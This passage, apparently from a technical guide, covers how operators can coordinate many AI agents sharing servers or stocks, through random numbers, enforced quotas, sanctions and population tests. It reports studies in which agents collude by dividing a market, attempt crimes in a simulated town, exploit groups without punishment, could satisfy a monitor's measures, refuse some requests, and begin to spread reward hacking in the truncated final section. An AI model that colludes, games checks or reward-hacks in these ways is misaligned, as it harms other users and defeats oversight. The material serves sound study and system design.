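The operator should control the format of its messages as carefully as their content. It should fix the exact wording and layout, test them with every model that many of its agents use, and test again when deployers change models or reasoning settings. Each test should record failures and waiting times separately for each deployer, and for people and agents where both use the service. The operator can't fully control what an agent reads, because a deployer's software may shorten a status report or surround it with other text, but it can reduce that risk by asking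 deployers to pass messages on unchanged.

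## Getting similar agents to choose differently

A language model turns its input into a probability for each possible answer. Two copies of a model given the same input produce the same probabilities, so only chance can make them choose differently. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) states this formally. If the copies are choosing between servers and the model strongly favours one, nearly all of them send their requests there.

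Researchers call reliance on a single model or algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting only one crop. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the best-known result, Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that decision-makers who all adopt the same algorithm can end up worse off because they all make the same errors, even if that algorithm is better than every alternative they have. Agents that use the same algorithm on a shared server can end up worse off even without errors, because a choice that is good for one agent becomes bad when they all make it.

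*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can avoid matching. People and 16 language models from 2025 or earlier named a city, a colour and so on, and earned a reward only if their answer differed from a partner's. Two people matched 4 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for two copies of a model. The models usually reasoned in writing that an obscure answer was best, but copies often picked the same obscure answer.

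### The two-server experiment

Ezaki and colleagues gave each of 16 agents one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. B could complete two jobs a round. A was down for two rounds and then recovered, with room for six jobs. The status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after the recovery. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones succeeded.

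An agent first had to discover that server A was working again. In one test, 12 jobs remained when A recovered. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents did not try A in any of 1,152 decisions when they had basic instructions or a reminder that the status report might be old. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A could recover and would stay up if it did. This made little difference when the status report was compact. With a longer report that dated each server's figures separately, 58 percent of Luna agents and 99 percent of Haiku agents tried A. The Haiku agents crowded onto A and completed an average of 6.1 of a possible eight jobs, while the Luna agents used both servers and completed 7.5.

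Showing agents the previous round's request counts could also reveal that A had recovered, because a success at A appeared in the counts before the status report reflected it. In one comparison, Haiku groups missed 20 percent of deadlines with the counts and 74 percent without them. But the counts also made agents move together. In a test without any failure, all 16 Luna agents went to A, the ten that A refused all went to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A.

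The agents then had to act on the discovery. The researchers set up a final round with nine jobs left and showed some groups a record of one successful request at A. The table gives averages over 24 groups per model.

| Model | Chose A without the record | Chose A with the record | Jobs completed without it | Jobs completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | Over 99% | 6.29 | 6.04 |
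| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45% | 100% | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 100% | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 98% | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 44% | 32% | 5.88 | 4.88 |

The record clearly helped Sol, whose agents had almost all been queueing for B, the smaller server. For the other four models, the planned tests showed no significant change in completed jobs. Gemini agents tended to choose B, and Ezaki and colleagues don't know why.

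The remaining problem was spreading demand. The two servers could have completed eight of the nine jobs, but all nine agents chose A, so three jobs failed and B stood idle. Each agent had a two-thirds chance of success at A. If one agent had chosen B instead, it would have been certain to succeed, and the switch would also have helped the group, as on the two roads.

### How well independent agents could do

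If m of the nine agents choose A and the rest choose B, the servers complete min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2) jobs. The total is eight if six or seven agents choose A. Identical agents with identical inputs can't decide which of them should choose B, so the best they can do is each choose A with a suitable probability, p.

To find p, consider one agent's effect on the total:

- If five or fewer of the other eight choose A, the group completes one more job when this agent chooses A than when it chooses B.
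- If exactly six of them choose A, its choice makes no difference.
- If seven or eight of them choose A, the group completes one more job when this agent chooses B.

The best p is about 0.74, where the first and last cases are equally likely, at about 34.5 percent each.

| Agents choosing A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 or fewer |
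| Probability | 6.7% | 21.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 12.7% | 5.6% |

The average, 7.40 jobs, is the independent-choice benchmark for this case. With the shared record, the four models that crowded onto A fell about 1.4 jobs short of it, and Gemini fell 2.5 short. A small set of groups can beat 7.40 by luck, but groups need some form of coordination to reliably complete eight.

### Comparing the remedies

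Ezaki and colleagues tested several ways to spread the agents out. Some gave each agent its own random number between 0 and 1. A partial rule told agents with a number below 0.22 (roughly two in nine) to choose B and left the rest free to choose. A complete rule also told the rest to choose A. The table shows average jobs completed without and with each remedy. All the agents had the success record. In the tests of rules, the agents without a rule also had random numbers.

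| Remedy | Haiku | Luna | Sol | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that nine agents are competing (compact report) | 6.00 → 6.00 | 7.67 → 6.75 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Show that nine agents are competing (longer report) | 6.00 → 6.00 | 6.00 → 7.42 | 7.21 → 7.38 (with random numbers) | Not tested |
| Partial rule, number of competitors hidden | 6.00 → 7.33 | 6.25 → 5.25 | Not tested | Not tested |
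| Partial rule, number of competitors shown | 6.00 → 7.38 | 7.12 → 7.67 | 7.38 → 7.46 | Not tested |
| Complete rule, number of competitors shown | 6.00 → 7.46 | 7.12 → 7.42 | 7.38 → 7.46 | Not tested |
| One random number for the whole group | 6.00 → 6.00 | 6.00 → 6.00 | 6.00 → 5.12 | 5.04 → 5.50 |
| A different random number for each agent | 6.00 → 6.00 | 6.00 → 6.17 | 6.00 → 7.25 | 5.04 → 7.25 |

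Telling agents the number of competitors made no difference to Haiku, and its effect on Luna depended on the layout of the status report.

The partial rule harmed Luna in the first test because 47 of the 87 agents that were free to choose also went to B, which left much of A unused. The same rule helped in a later test that showed agents the number of competitors. An operator who leaves some agents free therefore has to test how they respond to the rule.

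The complete rule was the most dependable. Sol and Haiku agents followed it exactly, and Luna agents followed it in all but two of 216 decisions. It didn't always fill both servers, because the number of agents that drew below 0.22 varied from group to group. With fresh numbers, it would average 7.37 jobs in the long run.

Comparing groups that shared one number with groups whose members saw different numbers isolates the effect of sharing an input, because the researchers used the same 24 numbers in both conditions and showed each to nine agents. Those nine agents were in the same group in one condition and in nine different groups in the other. Sol agents chose A almost equally often either way, in 160 and 158 of 216 decisions. But when a group shared a number, its members tended to make the same choice. Seventeen of the 24 Sol groups sent every request to A, while the other seven sent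 most of theirs to B and completed only two to four jobs.

Nobody told the agents in these two conditions what the numbers were for. In another test, Sol agents always chose A when their number was below 0.7 and chose B two-thirds of the time when it was higher. Haiku agents chose A whatever their number was. Opus agents refused to answer a third of the requests that included a number. An operator should therefore tell agents exactly how to use their numbers.

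An operator that runs both servers doesn't need the agents to choose between them. It can accept every request at a single address and send seven jobs to A and two to B, which completes eight of the nine every time. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinating AI could do this, but they have not compared one with a simple scheduler. Randomness is more useful when the servers belong to different operators and nobody can assign the work.

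Fixed roles are another way to make agents differ. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model collect coloured balls without communicating, and the copies failed whenever they chose the same one. Labelling them "Leader" and "Follower" didn't help, because neither could tell from the labels which balls to take. Agents that tried to predict each other's choices were right only about 30 percent of the time. The researchers then told agents to work out a division of labour from the task and their roles. Across a wider set of tasks, including some where agents had to choose the same target, these teams succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for teams that tried to predict each other.

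### Where the random numbers come from

Agents can break a tie with private numbers, but not with a number they can all see. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) notes that two users may still draw the same private number. Matches are unlikely with long decimals but common if agents pick from a short list.

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows that relying on agents' existing identifiers to make them choose differently can fail badly. Groups of four agents had to decide separately whether to take part in an activity, and a group did best if about a third of its agents took part. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash agents often divided a long identifier by the largest possible value and took part if the result was below one-third.

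| What the agents received | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random identifier for each agent | Close to independent choice | Close to independent choice |
| One random identifier for the whole group | 91% of groups unanimous | 88% of groups unanimous |
| Separate identifiers created in the same millisecond | 95% of agents took part | 93% of agents took part |

Only about a fifth of groups would have been unanimous if agents had chosen independently at the same average rates. The identifiers in the last row differed, but each began with the time it was created. They therefore all had low values, and nearly every agent took part.

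Telling agents to choose at random and independently of one another made unanimous groups less common, but 61 percent of Sol groups and 69 percent of Gemini groups that shared an identifier were still unanimous. When the researchers instead gave each agent a private random number, Sol, Gemini and Luna agents took part if the number was below one-third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 answers. The safest method is for ordinary software to draw a new number for each agent and each decision. The software could also make the choice itself, so that the result doesn't depend on how a model interprets the number.

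### Random delays in networks and car chargers

Operators can also spread demand over time. If the hypothetical service refuses 40 requests and tells each agent to retry in exactly ten seconds, all 40 arrive together again. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to a minute, about two arrive every three seconds. Network engineers call this random variation "jitter" and commonly add it to retries, as Ezaki and colleagues point out. The software that sends the requests can add the delay, so this method works with any model.

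British law requires something similar for electric cars. Many owners set their cars to charge when a cheap night rate begins, and Bird & Bird's *United Kingdom*, a law firm's guide, explains that charge points switching on or off together could destabilise the grid. Under regulation 11 of the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a smart charge point must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, with a maximum that can be changed remotely. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply if an equivalent delay has already happened or if the charge point is providing certain balancing services to the grid.

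The government's consultation *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (December 2025) set out plans to replace these regulations. The new rules would extend a random delay of up to ten minutes to electric heating and home batteries where there is "a risk of herding". The draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would revoke the 2021 regulations six months after ministers make the new ones. The government expected its first changes for charge points to take effect in late 2026, so manufacturers should check which version is in force.

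Suppose 10,000 cars are due to start charging at midnight, each drawing 7 kilowatts. If they all start at once, demand jumps by 70 megawatts. If each car waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 17 cars start each second and demand climbs steadily. The average owner loses five minutes of charging. The delay prevents the sudden surge, but by ten past twelve the cars are still drawing the full 70 megawatts, so a grid that can't supply that much also needs a way to ration power.

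### Mixing different models

Using different models sometimes helps agents choose differently. In the naming test by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models that were trying to differ matched 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for copies of the same model. Giving copies different personas also reduced matches, as did raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. None of these measures brought the match rate down to the human rate of 4 percent.

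Different models can also make the same choices. In one comparison by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for 91 to 95 percent of the identifiers because they tended to interpret identifiers in the same way. Independent choices would have matched about 53 percent of the time. Nobody tested these models together in a group. Johnson's groups of different models also overloaded scarce capacity when they learned from results.

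In the two-server case, a good mixture would need models that favor different servers. Suppose six of the nine agents run on Haiku and always choose A, and three run on Gemini and choose B 68 percent of the time, as they did with the shared record. A then fills up, B receives about two requests, and the group completes 7.7 jobs on average. That beats the independent-choice benchmark, because the agents no longer all have the same probability of choosing each server. Mixing Haiku with Opus instead would achieve almost nothing, since Opus also chose A.

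This calculation assumes that each model behaves in a mixed group as it did alone, and no one has tested that experimentally. An operator rarely controls which models deployers use, and an update to either model could upset the balance. A mixture that happens to work is useful, but random numbers with a complete rule are easier to maintain.

### When crowding together does no harm

Agents that all choose one server don't always waste capacity. Let n be the number of jobs waiting, h the number of rounds left, a the capacity of the server they all choose and b the capacity of the other. The number of jobs lost by crowding is

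min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

The first term is what both servers could finish in time, and the second is what the popular server can finish alone. Ezaki and colleagues checked the formula by changing one condition at a time.

| Situation | Calculation | Predicted loss | Haiku's loss | Luna's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, one round, capacities 6 and 2 | 8 − 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| A's capacity falls to 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
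| Only six jobs remain | 6 − 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds remain | 9 − 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luna lost less than predicted in the second case because about 9 percent of its agents chose B. But sharing the success record in that case still reduced Luna's completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75, because more agents had chosen B without the record.

If the operator of the hypothetical service split its capacity between a server that handles 40 requests a minute and one that handles 20, and 50 agents all chose the larger, ten requests would miss a one-minute deadline. With a two-minute deadline, none would be late, but ten would finish later than necessary. Crowding does more damage if refusing requests also uses up capacity, which the formula doesn't account for.

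Similarity can be useful when agents need to agree, for example on a file format. In the naming test, copies of a model trying to match did so 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues more generally that the common objections to monoculture fail or are not decisive, though it is mainly about decisions such as hiring and lending. Crowding may also fade if the environment responds to it. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, agents at first agreed almost completely on which carriers to use. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

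## Making the rules bind

A quota protects the service only if agents keep to it. Suppose each of the five organisations may send 12 requests a minute. The operator can ask deployers to put that limit in their agents' instructions. It can make the server refuse the thirteenth request, or accept that request and cut the organisation's quota the next day. Or it can let the agents agree on a limit themselves.

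Refusing a request that would break the rules prevents the breach, whatever the agent is trying to do. Cutting the agent's quota as punishment works only if someone detects the breach and the agent or its deployer then behaves differently.

### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction changes how likely an agent is to take an action but cannot prevent it (*Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, 2026). Small failure rates add up in a large group. If each of 100 agents independently keeps to its limit in 99 percent of minutes, at least one agent will break its limit in about 63 percent of minutes. A single breach rarely matters on a server, but copies of the same model may all break their limits in the same situation.

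*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them when software can enforce the rule. Software can easily enforce a quota but not a rule like "don't waste capacity", for which an instruction may be the best option. Every request also has to pass through the checking software automatically, because agents that are supposed to call it themselves can skip the call.

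### Sanctions in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of a written prohibition with enforced rules. Two AI agents ran competing firms that each chose how much of two products to make. The more the firms made of a product, the lower its price, a set-up economists call Cournot competition. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit and couldn't talk to each other, but they could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one product to the other.

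The experiment used six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs under each of three regimes. Collusion scores ranged from 0 to 4, based on how much more specialised and concentrated the market was than it would be if the firms competed.

| Regime | Average score | Strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | Severe collusion (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
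| Written prohibition in the prompt | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Published rules with enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition did not reliably help. It lowered the average score for Grok from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT from 2.93 to 3.60. The same notice included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, which was the reason to divide the market. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings.

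The enforced regime started with a public rulebook, a file that listed every status a firm could have and what would move it from one to another. A firm could go from good standing to a warning, then fines, then suspension. Fines began at 35 percent of a round's profit and rose to 75 and then 100 percent. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits that reduced their fines.

A program called the Oracle gathered the evidence without using a language model. It compared public figures with fixed thresholds and opened a case if, for example, one firm dominated a product. A second program, the Controller, imposed the sanctions and could do only what the rulebook allowed. It blocked 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

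The software recorded each case, its evidence and the resulting sanction in a log that it could add to but not alter. Each entry included a digital fingerprint of the rulebook, so an auditor could tell which version was in force. Because these steps are separate, a firm that disputes a fine can ask whether the evidence was wrong or the rulebook called for a different penalty.

The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction, so the experiment doesn't show that the threat of sanctions alone was enough. The fines also came with notices that gave each firm's current status and advised it to diversify. Agents that had only the written prohibition received no such feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The Oracle's evidence included the same two measures that determined the final score, so a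 firm that learned to satisfy the monitor would also have scored well.

### Why the result transfers only partly

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a penalty deters rule-breaking if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. In the earlier five-minute example, the first agent to double its requests gained 2.91 completed requests. Deterring this would take a penalty of at least 5.82 completed requests if the operator catches half of such breaches, and at least 29.1 if it catches one in ten.

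Several differences make this harder on a shared resource than in the market:

- A colluding firm can usually gain by breaking the arrangement and competing, so sanctions push it in a direction that already pays. An agent on a crowded server gains by taking more, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain every time.
- A fine reduces the profit that the firm's agent has instructions to maximise. An agent whose task is to finish a report has no such reason to care about a fine on its deployer.
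- The market had two firms and public output figures. A service with 100 agents has to work out who sent what.
- In runs with sanctions, the first one took effect around round five on average. In the fishery experiment, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied a plentiful lake in 2.6 rounds.

### Preventing breaches or punishing them

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared prevention with punishment in a simulated town where Grok agents could steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. When software blocked every crime before it took effect, the crime count was zero by design, but the agents still attempted 341 crimes across 18 runs.

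Punishment had much less effect. In one study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, though this mostly reflects a single agent whose prompt set it up to offend and who received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Better evidence seemed to help with the other agents. With a signed record of every action, the town could prove 92 percent of reported crimes, compared with 42 percent when it relied on witnesses. Fewer crimes occurred with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs.

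Other experiments also suggest that agents don't respond to penalties as people do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players chose how many of 20 tokens to put in a shared pot. When players could punish one another, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while agents' fell slightly. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while reasoning models joined the other group and exploited it.

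Fines probably worked better in the market because the agents' goal was money and they received notices showing what they were losing. An operator can't rely on that, so it should penalise deployers, who can lose money or quota and can change their agents' instructions. It should prevent breaches that software can detect by counting, and punish only those it can't recognise in advance, such as labelling routine work as urgent or opening a second account under another name.

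Who runs the enforcement also matters. In another of the town studies, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the system that checked for rule-breaking. There were no crimes when the host was honest, but when it cheated, the system let through 71 crimes by the host's own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, there were no crimes or false convictions in ten runs, despite the same cheating.

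Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind that record, and the agents had no way to attack it. The conflict of interest the researchers describe is still real. An operator that runs its own agents on a service it also polices should at least give the other deployers a log they can verify.

### Laws that agents write themselves

In Ostrom's experiments, people did best when they talked first and chose their own fines. Rehm gave AI agents a similar chance in the fishery where each of five agents needs seven units a round. After fishing, agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. A law could cap catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. Software tested each proposal on a copy of the fishery and returned faulty ones for repair. Voters then saw a one-sentence summary and a preview of the effects. Any law that won a majority ran automatically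 in every later round.

The table shows how often the lake lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, with 40 runs per condition. Agents that the group removed don't count as having starved, so a successful run may end with fewer than five agents.

| Sustainable catch, against a need of 35 | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

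The improvement when fish were plentiful may be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.035 on its own, but 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. Nearly half the net gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose groups went from no successes in five runs to four.

A catch of 28 feeds exactly four agents, so a group facing the worst shortage had to remove someone or draw on savings. Rehm tried three changes in this setting.

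| Change | Success rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | All 11 successful groups had removed agents |
| A starting reserve of 100 units | 27.5% | Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five agents |
| A single ruler instead of a vote | 15.0% | Not a statistically significant improvement |

The single ruler could enact any valid law, but runs with a ruler produced slightly fewer laws than runs with a vote, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of concentrated power.

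The 100-unit reserve should have worked far more often. Five agents living on a catch of 28 are seven units short each round, so the reserve would last 14 rounds, longer than the game. But the agents had to pass a law to release it, and groups from only three of the eight models ever passed one. An operator that builds a reserve should decide beforehand when and how to release it.

### How the ballot changed the vote

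Agents often proposed laws that would remove someone, but they rarely passed them. To find out why, Rehm took one such law from an earlier run and put versions of it to a vote about 2,400 times, with a smaller follow-up for the version that called for immediate removal without naming anyone.

| What the law did and what the preview showed | Approval |
|---|---|
| Removed an agent at once, and named it | 8.3% |
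| Removed an agent at once, without naming it | 15.0% |
| Would remove an agent in a later round, and named it | 32.6% |
| Would remove an agent in a later round, with no effects shown | 54.7% |

The preview covered only the current state of the fishery, so it didn't show a removal that had not yet been triggered. But the one-sentence summary mentioned the removal, as did two-thirds of the reasons voters gave, so voters weren't simply unaware of it. Showing voters the full program instead of the summary cut approval of the delayed removal from 74.3 to 35.4 percent, but it also cut approval of the immediate, named removal from 12.3 to 4.2 percent.

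These voters responded more to missing procedural safeguards than to harm to the removed agent. Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when a note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided. It fell by only 10 points when a note said that the removed agent would not survive.

The same problem could easily arise on a real service. A rule that suspends the heaviest user when a stock falls below 300 units appears to have no effect while the stock is at 900. Before approving the rule, whoever is responsible should see the results of a simulated shortage, including which organisations would lose access.

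### Imposed rules, voted rules and norms

Agents may not vote for the rules that work best. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that groups of six agents voted for with rules that an automated search had found beforehand. In one game, agents contributed tokens to a pool, and the software multiplied the total by 1.5 and shared it equally. The rules from the search told agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who didn't. These rules scored 0.470 out of a maximum of about 0.6, compared with 0.380 for voted rules and 0.332 for no rules.

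None of the 30 voting groups, across three games, proposed that agents pay to punish one another. But one voted rule that Niranjani and colleagues quote sets a 5 percent penalty for low contributions.

The ranking reversed when the researchers changed the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution lost value. The searched rules still made agents contribute and scored 0.477, below both voted rules (0.536) and no rules (0.513). The voters could see the new multiplier and adjust. All the agents ran on one model, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that a good rule can become harmful when conditions change.

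Groups can also develop norms, which are shared expectations about how to behave. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a shared fishery in which agents had to work out for themselves how their catches affected later rounds. Agents could pay to punish others, learn from those doing well, and vote each round on a norm written in plain language.

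Groups that could neither learn from others nor vote lasted an average of 16.2 rounds out of 50. Adding only learning from others raised the average slightly, to 17.6, while adding only voting raised it to 27.1. Copying successful agents can spread overfishing, because the agents that catch the most do best at first. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and the comparison didn't isolate the effect of punishment. It still suggests that an operator should regularly remind agents of an agreed limit, which takes almost no effort, and have software enforce it.

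### AgentCity's constitution

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a full constitution for agents with different owners. Agents write the working rules, software carries them out and people judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain where anyone can read them.

Agents can decide how to divide tasks, budgets and deadlines, but only people can change the foundational rules or the procedures for making new ones. Software checks each new rule against the constitution before it takes effect, which is meant to make unconstitutional rules "impossible, not merely punishable". Each agent has a responsible person, who loses a deposit if the agent misbehaves. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents and order sanctions, and nobody linked to a participating agent may serve on it.

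There is little evidence yet that this works. Ruan and Zhang planned 40 runs with 200 agents each, followed by tests with up to 1,000, but their April 2026 paper reports only small pilots with five agents. In September, Rehm noted that AgentCity had still reported no completed evaluation. The planned runs also replace the human judges with a fixed decision program, so they won't show how well real people would handle disputes. Ruan and Zhang estimate monthly spending of $98,700 and income of $51,000 unless people adjust the settings.

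The division of authority is still useful in a much simpler system. The operator of the hypothetical service could let agents trade places in the queue while barring them from changing the quotas or penalties.

### Penalties, appeals and approval

*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) contrasts Ostrom's graduated sanctions with the "grim trigger" of game theory, in which one breach ends cooperation for good. A mild first penalty works as a warning and gives users a chance to correct a mistake. For deployers that label routine requests as urgent, the operator might use a scale like this invented one:

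| Confirmed incident within 90 days | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| First | A warning, with the evidence | Expires after 30 days |
| Second | No urgent requests for a day | Automatic |
| Third | No urgent requests for a week, and a quarter less capacity | Two weeks without an incident |
| Fourth | Suspension, once a person has reviewed the case | The deployer shows that it has fixed the cause |

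The operator should count incidents rather than individual requests. If each request counted, a faulty agent could mislabel a thousand in a minute, and its deployer would go from a warning to suspension before anyone had read the warning. Because a warning does the deployer no harm, the later penalties have to be severe enough to make repeated breaches not worthwhile. Deployers should know the scale of penalties in advance, although publishing the exact detection thresholds would also show them how much they could break the rules without being caught.

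Deployers need a way to appeal because automatic evidence can be wrong. Five organisations that all send requests at nine o'clock may look as if they are coordinating, even if the only reason is that their staff start work then. Someone independent of both the operator and the deployers should decide the appeal. During the appeal, the operator can keep a capacity limit in place, since lifting it could harm everyone else, but should not collect a fine.

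For a depletable stock, the operator should build a reserve while supplies are good. If agents need 90 units a round and the sustainable yield might fall to 70 for 12 rounds, the reserve should hold at least 240 units. The release rule should state how large a shortage must be before the operator opens the reserve, and how much each organisation then receives.

Agents can help draft and test new rules, but people who represent the deployers should approve any change to quotas, penalties or the reserve. Each rule should have an expiry date, so that someone has to check whether the conditions it was written for still hold.

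## Testing the whole group and stopping it in time

An operator can find out whether its sharing rule, messages and penalties work together only by running many agents on the service at once. For example, an agent that sends one request a minute would pass any test in which it had the server to itself, but 100 copies could overload it. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to test the whole system, not just its components. They add that failures between agents often take many rounds to develop, so a test of single questions and answers will miss them.

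The size of the group also changes the result. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that when language models play a coordination game, their interaction can amplify the biases of individual models, create new ones or override the models' preferences. These effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents followed the majority in groups of 20 to 500 and found that this tendency stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew.

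Published tests use far fewer agents than some real deployments. According to *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, while its published data on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. The tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to support the paper's advice to test large groups in a controlled environment before deploying them.

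### Hundreds of agents in three games

Large tests are expensive if a model has to make every decision. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by having each model write its strategy in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words, then turned them into short programs that played 20 rounds of a game. Half the instructions asked for a "collective" strategy that put the group first, and half for a "selfish" one. The models wrote 9,216 programs, and a developer could read any of them before using it.

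In one game, players drew on a stock that regrew. If they all held back, together they took half the stock each round and it recovered fully, but if they all took the larger amount, they emptied it for good in one round. In another game, players contributed to a shared pot, and in the third they had to contribute enough to prevent a disaster.

The researchers ran groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs, with 200 random draws for each mix of collective and selfish strategies. Groups of four Gemini programs managed the stock well whatever the mix. In groups of 64, even Gemini programs that all used collective strategies scored only about halfway between the worst and best possible total welfare. An operator that tested only groups of four would have approved a model that did badly in groups of 64.

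Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could see how well others were doing and tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. The table gives averages over 100 simulations.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users still choosing "collective", groups of 4 | Users still choosing "collective", groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
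| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better partly because some of them happened to contain only collective users, who then earned enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four will contain only collective users, while a random group of 64 practically never will.

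The programs could take only two actions and couldn't communicate. No operator limited them, and the simulated users cared only about earnings. The researchers therefore treat the results as signs of risk rather than forecasts. Still, an operator should expect some deployers to choose more aggressive settings after launch, and should include agents with those settings in its tests.

### Running a population test

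A population test runs many agents together on a copy of the resource and scores the collective result. The operator should write down the pass marks before the first run, because it is easy to excuse a bad result after seeing it. These are invented marks for the hypothetical service:

| Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Overload | More than 60 requests in no more than 5% of minutes |
| Idle capacity | On average, no more than three places a minute empty while agents still have work |
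| Shared stock, if there is one | Never below half its carrying capacity |
| Who bears the cost | No deployer waits more than twice as long as another, on average, and people wait no longer than agents |

The operator then chooses an expected setting and at least two alternatives for each factor that could change the result:

| Factor | Expected | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 requests a minute | 45 and 30 |
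| Number of agents | 100 | 50 and 200 |
| Models | The mix that deployers report | All on one model; all on the next version |
| Messages | The planned status report | No report; a reworded one |
| Human users | 10% of users | None; 50% |

Testing every combination would take 243 settings. Changing one factor at a time takes 11, and the operator can then combine the worst value of each factor in a twelfth. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment, adding complexity gradually, and injecting faults, such as a delayed report or a tool that returns contradictory results.

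Each setting needs many runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the software's random draws. If a group fails in 5 percent of runs, there is still a 36 percent chance that 20 runs will all succeed. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5 percent. One long run can't replace many short ones, because what happens in one minute affects the next.

The five deployers should supply the agents they plan to use, and the operator's terms can require this. If a deployer can't supply its agent, the operator can build a stand-in, but the test then depends on the operator's guesses about another organisation's agent. Results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of competitors and six months later faces dozens with different strategies. A new model version or a new deployer is a good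 reason to repeat the test.

### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent that follows the rules when it works alone may break them after seeing another agent do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments, recording each one's design and predictions beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were not to write code around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

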